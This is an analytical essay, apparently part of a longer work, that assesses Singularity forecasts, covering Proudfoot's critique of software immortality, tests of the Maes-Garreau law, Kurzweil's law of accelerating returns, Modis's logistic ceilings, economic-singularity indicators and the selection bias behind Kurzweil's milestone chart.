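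Bringsjord had a sounder objection to predictions based on processor speed, which he called "some kind of hardware fetish" in Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022). He said the hard part is working out which processes to run. This objection still applies to anyone who dates the Singularity from hardware alone, but not to Good, whose argument has no premise about processor speeds.

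### Proudfoot on living as software

In the other chapter, "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticizes the hope of surviving death as software, which she finds in Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Bostrom. That hope rests on Kurzweil's patternism, the view that a person is a pattern.

Proudfoot's main objection is that a person, unlike a pattern, can't be copied. Suppose a computer runs two copies, B and C, of a dead woman, A. If the same pattern makes the same person, then A is B and A is C, so B is C. But B and C are in different places and lead different lives. A patternist could say that A "survives as" both of them without being identical to either. Proudfoot answers that, in that case, whatever survives my death isn't me.

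Upgrades raise a similar problem. If a person is only a pattern, then adding a new ability ends that person and starts another. Tipler replied that the old and new patterns only have to be sufficiently close. But small changes add up, so A can be close to B, and B to C, while A is not close to C. Proudfoot tries to defend his reply with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. It might be half true that A is B, half true that A is C, and false that B is C. This removes the contradiction, but someone would have to explain what it means for an identity to be half true. She also cites the philosopher Gareth Evans's argument that identity can't be indefinite. If it could, B might have the property of being indefinitely identical to A. A doesn't have that property, since A is definitely A, so A and B must be different.

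Francis Heylighen, who wrote the published reply, called this "analytic nitpicking". He argued that personal identity is vague in ordinary life, and that he is the same man as forty years ago because of continuity, although his atoms and most of his knowledge have changed. Gradually replacing his body with electronic parts might preserve that continuity, but a replica that a machine made decades after his death would not. This answers the puzzle about upgrades fairly well, though it means giving up the resurrection of the dead, a large part of what Proudfoot was attacking.

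Proudfoot comes closest to a debunking argument when she discusses Kurzweil. He concedes that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him. He sees that this is a problem for patternism but keeps it as his "personal philosophy". Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding. She looks for a motive in terror management theory, the psychological theory that awareness of death produces a terror that people control by believing in immortality and powerful protectors. She adds in a footnote that none of this falsifies the Singularity hypothesis.

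The AI results of 2025 and 2026 do not affect her premises, because nobody has uploaded a person. Even if a program imitated Kurzweil well enough to fool his friends, we would still have to ask whether it was Kurzweil. Her argument does not count against the forecast of superhuman machine intelligence, since machines could outthink everyone alive without resurrecting anyone. The promises she attacks, new bodies and resurrection, most resemble religion and are much less well supported than that forecast.

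### Testing the wishful-thinking explanation

If fear of death drives the forecasts, forecasters should tend to choose dates within their own lifetimes. Maes's colleagues seemed to do this, since nearly all of them expected uploading to arrive when they were about 70. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned this into a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the Maes-Garreau point, the last date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

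Kelly admitted that he hadn't checked many other predictions, and according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept Maes's data. Kelly's wording is also so loose that any date before the forecaster's death fits. A thirty-year-old who expects something within twenty years satisfies the law without any wishful thinking. The claim that the dates cluster just before death is more telling.

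Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested that version in *How We're Predicting AI*, using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. The institute was not neutral, since Yudkowsky had co-founded it to prepare for the Singularity, but the data are public. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, usually the date the forecaster gave even odds or the middle of a range.

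For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. They scored each one by the number of years between that date and the predicted arrival of AI, so a score of zero meant that the forecaster expected AI in the year of his death. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, scored within five years of zero, and they concluded that the law was false for their data. They gave no figure for what chance would produce, but if the scores had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after death, about nine of the 55 would have fallen within that range.

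AI Impacts later tried another method on a newer version of the data. If forecasters predicted that AI would arrive around the time of their own deaths, a sixty-year-old would expect it roughly thirty years sooner than a thirty-year-old would, and age would have a strong negative correlation with the predicted wait. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Maes had asked about uploading, which might save people from dying, but both tests concern human-level AI, which wouldn't in itself do so. AI Impacts points out that the law could still hold for predictions like those about uploading. So wishful thinking remains a reasonable explanation for the hope of immortality, though it did badly as an explanation for the predicted dates of human-level AI.

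Armstrong and Sotala did find that about a third of the predictions, 34 of 95, put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. That is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too late for anyone to refute him during his career. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. This fits the debunking argument better than the Maes-Garreau law does, because people who say "in twenty years" in every decade are not responding to evidence. But two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and the failed ones were bound to look short-term because long-range predictions hadn't yet had time to fail.

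The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, but Armstrong and Sotala took it to show who was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

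Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation and found that 54 per cent of those from people working on artificial general intelligence fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those from other AI researchers. The difference could be due to bias, or people who think general AI is close may be more likely to work on it. The correction doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which used forecasters' ages.

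Hope also poorly explains why some people who dread superhuman AI expect it soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of 421 forecasters who leaned towards early dates and a high risk of catastrophe. A critic could reply that dread of the end is as apocalyptic as hope for it, but if both count as signs of religious motivation, almost any attitude towards the prediction would seem to count.

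### Forecasts against events

Whatever the motives, some of the dates have now passed.

| Forecaster | Forecast | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computers pass a short conversation test 30 per cent of the time by 2000 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The Singularity in 2021 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
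| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open, though chatbots have passed short versions |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | Open |

Vinge also gave a tighter deadline. *The End Is A.I*, a sceptical Popular Science article, quotes the claim from his 1993 paper that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023. Whether he missed it depends on what counts as having the means, since the systems of late 2026 descend directly from those of 2023. The 2026 systems beat nearly everyone at mathematics and programming but still fail at a fair amount of ordinary work. His wider window looks much more plausible than it did ten years ago.

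Kurzweil has made far more predictions than Vinge, and in 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Part of the gap is to be expected, because a forecaster will grade his own loosely worded predictions more generously than a stranger would. Outsiders should scrutinise both sides, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh do in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which examines Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts alongside well-known arguments against AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

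Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions that can be checked. One of the bluntest sceptics, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, wrote in Edge (2013), twenty years after Vinge's paper, "It's just not happening." He said that hardware wasn't advancing uncontrollably and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. His argument was mostly about money and power. Google had just hired Kurzweil, but Sterling thought a commercial company would never pay for the end of the human era. He argued that the Singularity had no business model and that nobody who mattered wanted it. He thought we were instead getting the glut of unabsorbed technical riches that Vinge had described.

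Sterling was right that no Singularity was under way in 2013, and nobody can yet judge whether his remark about self-awareness was right. But his main argument proved wrong within about a year, when Google bought DeepMind, a London company founded to build general AI. Several of the world's richest companies now have a business model for building superhuman machines and are competing to do it.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more precise forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but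 by Todd's count the companies had reached 100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

Earlier scorings found smaller errors. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a survey of 352 AI researchers with what had happened six years later, and found their expectations for 32 milestones about right. Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The large misses are therefore recent, and Todd's scoring covers only 18 months. Forecasting revenue and test scores is also very different from forecasting the end of human history. Even so, the experts in Todd's scoring expected too little, when they should have expected too much if wishful thinking had been the main influence on their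 opinions. The company heads did err in the direction of their interests, but only slightly.

### Whether believers revise

The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) suggests that asking whether Kurzweil is accurate misunderstands prophecy. On this view, his predictions, like science fiction, are valuable for what they reveal about how people see human nature. This reading is generous, but Kurzweil wouldn't accept it, since he publishes dates for his predictions and grades himself on them.

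A better way to tell forecasters from prophets is to see how they respond to new evidence. Moving a date after it has passed is weak evidence of forecasting, because preachers do that too. Forecasters revise their views in both directions, before the deadline. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel grew more pessimistic about AI progress because models weren't learning on the job as people do. He changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. Yudkowsky filed the essay that named 2021 under "obsolete" on his own website.

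Some sceptics have made claims that are harder to disprove. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kelly argued that exponential growth looks as though it is about to shoot upwards from any point on the curve, and that people living through a great transition can't perceive it. He reposted the essay twenty years later, noting that he still thinks the Singularity is an illusion. He writes that it will always seem about to happen, even if the real change is already behind us, and it is hard to think of anything AI could do that would count against this claim.

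Kurzweil has kept 2029 for more than a quarter of a century and 2045 for about two decades. That may be stubbornness, but a forecaster whose expectations were being met would also keep his dates. The 2029 forecast is easier to check than the 2045 one. Armstrong and Sotala cite the prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as a model of a verifiable prediction. For 2045, Kurzweil predicts that we will multiply our intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, but nobody has defined a unit for measuring such an increase.

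## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil has kept to his dates because he thinks they follow from a law. He set it out in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), four years before *The Singularity is Near*. In it he gives examples of how each stage of evolution speeds up the next. In biology, DNA preserved the results of earlier experiments, and once animals had basic body plans, organs such as the brain could evolve quickly. In technology, people use one generation of tools to make the next. Kurzweil wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use existing computers to design new ones.

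Kurzweil reckons that life's first steps took billions of years, that *Homo sapiens* emerged over hundreds of thousands, and that a "paradigm shift", or fundamental change of method, now takes only a few years. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Counting the first decade at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth gives 20,460 years. The same method gives Kurzweil's figure of 25 calendar years for the first hundred years of progress. If the rate instead rises smoothly, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred take 30 calendar years.

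The 25 years ended in January 2026. Nobody can say whether a century's worth of progress occurred in that time, because Kurzweil gives no unit for measuring progress.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, draws an absurd conclusion from similar figures. Kurzweil says that the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into 20 years at the year 2000's rate of progress, and that we would match them in the next 14 years, then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the period until, after fifteen steps, or about 27 years, a century's worth of change takes eight hours. But endless halving turns Kurzweil's exponential into a hyperbola. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the successive periods shrink more and more slowly, lasting about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years.

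### A cascade of S-curves

According to Kurzweil, each technology follows an S-curve and levels off as the method reaches its limits. Engineers then turn to another method, which starts a new S-curve. He thinks the curves together make a lasting exponential. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

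His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second each performed for $1,000. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed for a given price kept rising through all four changes, and it rose faster over time, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. This shows that progress in computing doesn't have to stop when one kind of component reaches its limits. But all four changes happened in one industry, so the chart can't show that technology in general progresses this way.

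Critics often compare such trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process has two resources that don't run out in the same way: its own growing stock of methods and the variety of its surroundings, which keep offering new options. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but in 2001 he didn't expect us to come near that limit this century.

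### Deriving the exponential

The essay also contains a short mathematical model. V is the speed of the computers that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

V = C₁ × W

W = C₂ × (V added up over time)

According to the second line, knowledge grows at the rate C₂V. Since V = C₁W by the first line, this rate equals C₁C₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially. Computing speed does too, because V is a fixed multiple of W. If C₁C₂ is about 0.35 a year, for example, both double every two years.

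The assumption that speed is proportional to knowledge is fairly modest. Kurzweil calls it conservative, because a better circuit and a better processor design multiply each other's effects. The acceleration comes from the other, much stronger assumption, which makes computing the only source of new knowledge, with no separate contribution from engineers. It also implies that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know.

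Kurzweil's model is the case of Sandberg's growth formula, X′ = gX^φ, in which φ is exactly 1. If discoveries get harder to make, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing speed, then φ is ½, knowledge increases only as the square of the time elapsed, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If φ were 1.1, knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date. All three cases include the feedback that Kurzweil describes, in which better computers help people build better computers, so the feedback alone doesn't produce exponential growth. Whether growth is exponential depends on the value of φ, which has to be measured.

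A plain exponential also grew too slowly to fit Kurzweil's data, so he added N, spending on computing. He assumed that N grows exponentially and that knowledge grows in proportion to N × V. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to N, so it rises exponentially and knowledge follows a double exponential. Kurzweil makes an error in solving these equations. His printed solution simplifies to a constant raised to the square of the time, a curve whose percentage growth rate rises only linearly. The error matters little, because both his equations and the formula he fits to the historical data give a double exponential. The assumption about N matters more, because the model doesn't explain why spending should grow exponentially. If spending levelled off, the curve would return to a plain exponential.

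For $1,000, the fitted formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900, about 2.5 billion in 2000 and 10^58 in 2100.

### From trend to destiny

In the first chapter of *The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil extends the law to the whole history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs, each with its own way of storing information. In the first, physics and chemistry, information is stored in the structure of atoms and molecules. In the second it is stored in DNA, in the third in the patterns of brains, and in the fourth in the designs of human technology. The fifth epoch begins with the Singularity, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy of the universe for computing.

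In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace how Kurzweil turns a trend in computer hardware into a purpose. He calls the growth of order "the ultimate story of our world", describes the spread of order as the purpose of technological change, and calls the Singularity our destiny. His 2001 essay already defines order in terms of purpose, as "how well the information fits a purpose", and says that in evolution the purpose is survival. But survival, cheap calculation and filling the universe with intelligence are three different purposes. Kurzweil has no scale for comparing the order in a genome with the order in a microchip, so the six epochs are not points on a single measured curve.

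In his 2004 statement for Edge, Kurzweil writes that technological evolution "seeks to improve capabilities", and then that innovators seek to improve things by multiples. The second claim is unobjectionable because innovators are people and have aims, but it can't apply to the first three epochs, when nobody existed to have aims.

Bess compares Kurzweil with Hegel and Teilhard, who also saw history as growing towards a set end, as an acorn grows into an oak. He argues that no evidence could confirm or refute such a view, since we would have to stand outside history to check it. He also points to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a few decisions could have led to nuclear war. His first argument applies only to the claim that history has a set end, because anyone can check a forecast of computing speed. The missile crisis also counts against the forecast, because an extrapolation can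 hold only if nothing stops the process, and Kurzweil's equations have no term for a catastrophe.

The American historian Henry Adams turned a growth curve into a law of history long before Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini recount that Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on the growth of coal production, and later extended it to human thought. In a 1909 essay, he divided modern history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years would be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and a final phase of four. Thought would then reach its limit in 1921, or in about 2025 if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer.

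Both dates have passed. Coal output roughly doubled every ten years in the nineteenth century, and at that rate it would have grown about four-thousandfold by the 2020s. It grew roughly tenfold. Total energy use didn't keep doubling every ten years either. So even if coal was only one S-curve and oil, gas and nuclear power followed, as Kurzweil could say, the cascade didn't continue the exponential in this case.

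### Modis and the missing ceiling

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data on cosmic milestones Kurzweil used in his book, reviewed the book harshly. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) accuses Kurzweil of relying on a mathematical function when he should have looked for a natural law.

Modis starts with R², a number between 0 and 1 that Kurzweil prints on his graphs to show how well an exponential fits the data. He objects that a steep line and a nearly flat one can be perfectly correlated, although one is a terrible description of the other. His general point is right, because data from the early part of a logistic curve will give an exponential an R² close to 1 even if growth is about to slow down. But his example is a little unfair, since a standard fitting procedure would never choose the flat line for steep data.

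In a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he fitted a logistic and an exponential curve to the output of the American economy. The logistic fit better, with a chi-square error of 1,112 compared with 3,250 for the exponential. A logistic will nearly always fit at least as well because it has an extra adjustable number, its ceiling, but this gap is large. Modis concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013.

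Modis also criticizes Kurzweil's "knee", the supposed start of explosive growth. When he drew the same exponential at four scales, the knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Kurzweil more or less conceded this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), where he agreed with Kevin Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". By explosive growth, he meant growth with a large effect on society. When the early internet went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million nodes changed the world. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the knee a level of social impact, which someone has to judge, rather than a feature of the curve.

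The most important objection is that real growth is logistic. The rate of logistic growth depends on how much growth has already happened and how much remains, so growth slows as it approaches the ceiling. Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology grows this way and that even the overall exponential must eventually level off, so he and Modis disagree mainly about how high the ceiling is.

In 2006, Modis tried to estimate how far up the S-curve the knee falls in familiar cases. If the world's population explosion began around 1950, the knee was at 2.5 billion people, or 28 per cent of a ceiling of 9 billion. Some historians date the explosion from the seventeenth century, which gives 8 per cent. For American oil production, he got 10 per cent. For transistors on a chip, he accepted Gordon Moore's view that about five more doublings were left, a factor of 32 at most, which put the knee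 at around 3 per cent. In all these cases, the ceiling was no more than about thirty times as high as the knee.

He then applied this factor to Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers. If the trend continues to 2045, they will reach 6 × 10^23 operations per second. Treating that as the knee, Modis concluded that computing power would never exceed 10^25, whereas Kurzweil had forecast 10^50 and beyond. (Thirty times 6 × 10^23 is actually 1.8 × 10^25, but the difference is trivial beside a gap of 25 orders of magnitude.)

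The calculation is weak because it relies on the knee, which Modis had just said could not be defined rigorously. In the chip example he put the knee at the present day, but by 2012 he had moved it. Only about three more doublings then seemed to be left, which put chips at 12.5 per cent of their ceiling. His population figures show how unreliable such ceilings are. Twentieth-century data gave him a ceiling of about 9 billion people. Fitting the same kind of curve to the past two thousand years gave him 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many, though he warned that this figure could be out by 75 per cent.

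Even if the calculation were sound, it would barely weaken the forecast for 2045. Kurzweil's working estimate for a human brain is 10^16 calculations per second, so Modis's ceiling would still allow a machine with the raw speed of a billion brains. It would rule out only the later stages Kurzweil predicts, in which intelligence fills the universe.

### Testing both men's ceilings

In his 2012 chapter, Modis used the same method to forecast internet use and announced the end of the internet rush. He wrote that use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and that in the European Union it should not rise much above 67 per cent. Outside both, it would grow from 18 to 33 per cent in ten years. More than 90 per cent of Americans now use the internet, and so do well over half the people in the rest of the world.

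He also thought that the time between new versions of Microsoft Windows had peaked with Windows XP and would keep shrinking as the technology ran out. But the gap between Windows 10 and the next version was about six years, longer than the gap after XP.

Modis did expect internet use to start growing again after a decade or so, on a new S-curve. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011), he accepts that S-curves follow one another but says that periods of slow growth separate them. His 2012 chapter adds that the sequence itself has a ceiling, because the small S-curves fit inside a larger one. The discovery of the chemical elements, for example, came in four waves over three centuries and then levelled off. This is a good reply to Kurzweil in principle, since a sequence of S-curves doesn't guarantee endless growth. But it makes Modis's own ceilings very hard to test, because any growth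 past a ceiling can be explained as the start of a new curve.

Kurzweil answered the 2012 chapter in the collection by Eden and colleagues. He said that the number of people doing anything will obviously level off, and that his law concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, not economic output, population or nuclear power. He calculated from the physics of computing that "trillions fold improvement" was still to come before computing reached its ceiling, about as much as it had already achieved.

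A trillionfold improvement is about forty doublings, so at Kurzweil's rate of one a year, computers would achieve it by the early 2050s. The formula in his 2001 essay would take $1,000 worth of computing past 10^50 calculations per second by about 2090, although he said then that the limits would not matter in this century. His limits leave room for growth until 2045, his date for the Singularity, but computers would probably reach them before the sixth epoch.

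The reply also narrows the law considerably. In 2001 Kurzweil said it applied "to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and one of his charts showed the number of internet hosts, which must also level off. The narrower law has decent evidence, but it can't support the claim that life and technology form a single accelerating trend.

### Whether technology as a whole is accelerating

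If the broad law is true, the acceleration should show up in the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, which examines the economic claims in Kurzweil's 2005 book, quotes a forecast that growing wealth would make the debt that people worried about "seem like a molehill by 2040".

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, came close to measuring the φ in Kurzweil's model. They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

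In Kurzweil's model, exponentially growing inputs should have produced a double exponential, but in chips they produced only a steady exponential. Density rose about three-millionfold over the period while research effort rose eighteenfold, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. With a fixed number of researchers, density would then have grown roughly as the fifth power of time, with a percentage growth rate that started high and kept falling. Companies kept the growth exponential by hiring more and more people. This is the best evidence against the law as Kurzweil derived it. However, it comes from a time when people did the research, and machines that could do it themselves might increase the effort much faster than hiring can.

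The economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017) asks what the economy would look like on the way to runaway growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a working paper that a journal published in 2021. He defines runaway growth as more than 20 per cent a year. Cheap computing isn't enough to cause it, because people also need goods such as food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials.

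The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between information capital (computers and software) and labour is below 1, the scarce input limits growth, however cheap computing becomes. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production, and growth accelerates without limit because the economy can produce more of that capital. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise steeply, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero.

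Nordhaus ran six tests on American data, and four were negative or ambiguous. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, should have been accelerating, but it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014. The other two tests were weakly positive. Capital's share of national income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, but at that pace it would not reach 80 per cent, the level at which growth took off in his simulation, until around 2100.

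These data predate modern AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. Three of its twelve indicators are Nordhaus's tests, and the others include interest rates and electricity generation.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
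| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century from runaway growth | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, could point either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for now, hard to measure |

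Of the twelve indicators in July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong results are less impressive than they sound, because the lab compares each indicator with a forecast that holds its trend flat after 2010. An older upward trend can therefore count as strong evidence simply by continuing, as happened with both indicators. Output growth was around its historical average, which supports neither Kurzweil's acceleration nor the slowdown that Modis expected from 2013, although his curve implied only a gentle slowdown at first.

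The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had been more optimistic in February. He claimed that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible, because the government had cut its estimate of job gains in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests that companies may have been cutting surplus hours left over from the last downturn, which raises output per hour even without new technology. Growth in capital had also slowed, whereas a boom driven by new machines should have sped it up.

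## The chart of cosmic milestones

Economic statistics cover a few centuries at most, but Kurzweil's law is supposed to hold for billions of years. His main evidence for that longer period is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which he prints in several versions in the first chapter of *The Singularity is Near*. Each point marks a major event. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one.

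The best-documented version begins with the origin of the Milky Way and ends with the internet. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present. The gap before the next event is 6 billion years for the Milky Way, about 6,000 years for agriculture, and 125 years for the steam engine. Kurzweil takes this line as evidence for his law. If he is right, the chart provides a single scale for comparing genes with microchips, which his six epochs lack.

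### Where the dates come from

Deciding which events count as milestones, such as including the first flowering plants but not the first snakes, is a matter of judgment, and Modis made most of those decisions for Kurzweil's chart. In his review of Kurzweil's book, Modis says that all the data for the graphs in its first chapter came from two of his own articles. He had collected fourteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity.

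Modis had wanted the lists to be independent and admits he "did not succeed very well". The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer gave him a list without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list was made up of his own guesses. He thought the other twelve lists had heavily biased both of these lists. Some of the sources were weak, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" ran from the Big Bang to the internet with its own dates. Most of the others came from specialists, who concentrated on the period they knew.

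Modis merged the lists into a set of "canonical" milestones, each a cluster of events that several lists placed at about the same time. Kurzweil then added a merged list to the fourteen and claimed to have fifteen independent sources. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others, so it contained no new information.

The merging also affects the shape of the chart. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) describes the procedure for an updated set of 128 events since the domestication of fire. He sorts the events into time bins that get geometrically wider further back in time, and each peak in the number of events per bin becomes a milestone. Two events 50 years apart can therefore be separate milestones if they are recent, but will fall into the same bin if they are very old. These bins push the milestones towards even spacing on a logarithmic scale,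 which is the pattern the chart shows.

The new sources are no more independent than the old ones. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the few scientists who contributed had already seen his list, and each suggested only one or two additions. Another 25 milestones came from ChatGPT, and Modis checked and edited them.

### A straight line by construction

The main objection to the chart is that the straight line would appear even if nothing had accelerated. Suppose someone picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each gap is 90 per cent of the age of the event that begins it. These points form a straight line on a log-log plot only because the person picked one event for each power of ten.

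Any other fixed ratio also works. If each event is r times as old as the next, the gap after it is its age multiplied by 1 − 1/r. With r = 10 the gap is 90 per cent of the age, and with r = 2 it is 50 per cent. Modis's milestones go from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago in 26 steps, so r averages about 2.3.

| Milestone in Modis's list | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next | Gap as a share of age |
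|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the Milky Way | 10 billion | 6 billion | 60% |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 34% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 55% |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

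Across the list, the share ranges from 34 to 90 per cent, with a median of about 50. So one rule summarises the chart: each milestone is very roughly twice as old as the next.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post published soon after Kurzweil's book, derives the line in this way and suggests why people make such lists. A list-maker wants to cover a very long time and include recent events that readers care about. On an ordinary timeline of the Earth, all of human history would be too thin to see. The obvious solution is a timeline marked in powers of ten. If events are spread evenly along it, the gaps between them are always proportional to their age. Someone living today might reduce the sixteenth century to the Reformation, while listing radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet for the twentieth. A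 list-maker in 1600 would have found as many great events in the previous hundred years.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber came to a similar conclusion about his own list. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* sets out the chapters of human history at intervals that keep halving, counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans begin to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, and the personal computer and the web come at half a lifetime. Schmidhuber says the dates fit to within little more than 10 per cent. He also warns readers to take the list with a grain of salt, because he was very keen to witness the convergence and, having been born in 1963, could hardly expect to live long past 2040.

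Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus had crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would converge around 1540. He suggests that both people and history books may give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length the further back they go. The events of two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as those of four to eight lifetimes ago. People in any era would see important events crowding towards their own time, which might be why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

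Kelly makes much the same argument on The Technium. He says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. This doesn't follow from the straight line alone, because if milestones really had been getting closer together on the way to some fixed date, an unbiased chart from 1800 would have pointed to that same date. Kelly is predicting what Franklin would have listed as milestones, and to test that prediction we need lists that people made in the past.

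Henry Adams's shrinking phases of history are one such list, and they converged on 1921, only twelve years after he published them. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, gives a more recent example: the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation and gay rights. He says that anyone who had plotted these in the 1960s would have seen a curve of moral progress heading for a singularity around 1969. Two examples can't settle the matter, but both convergences fell close to the time of the people who expected them.

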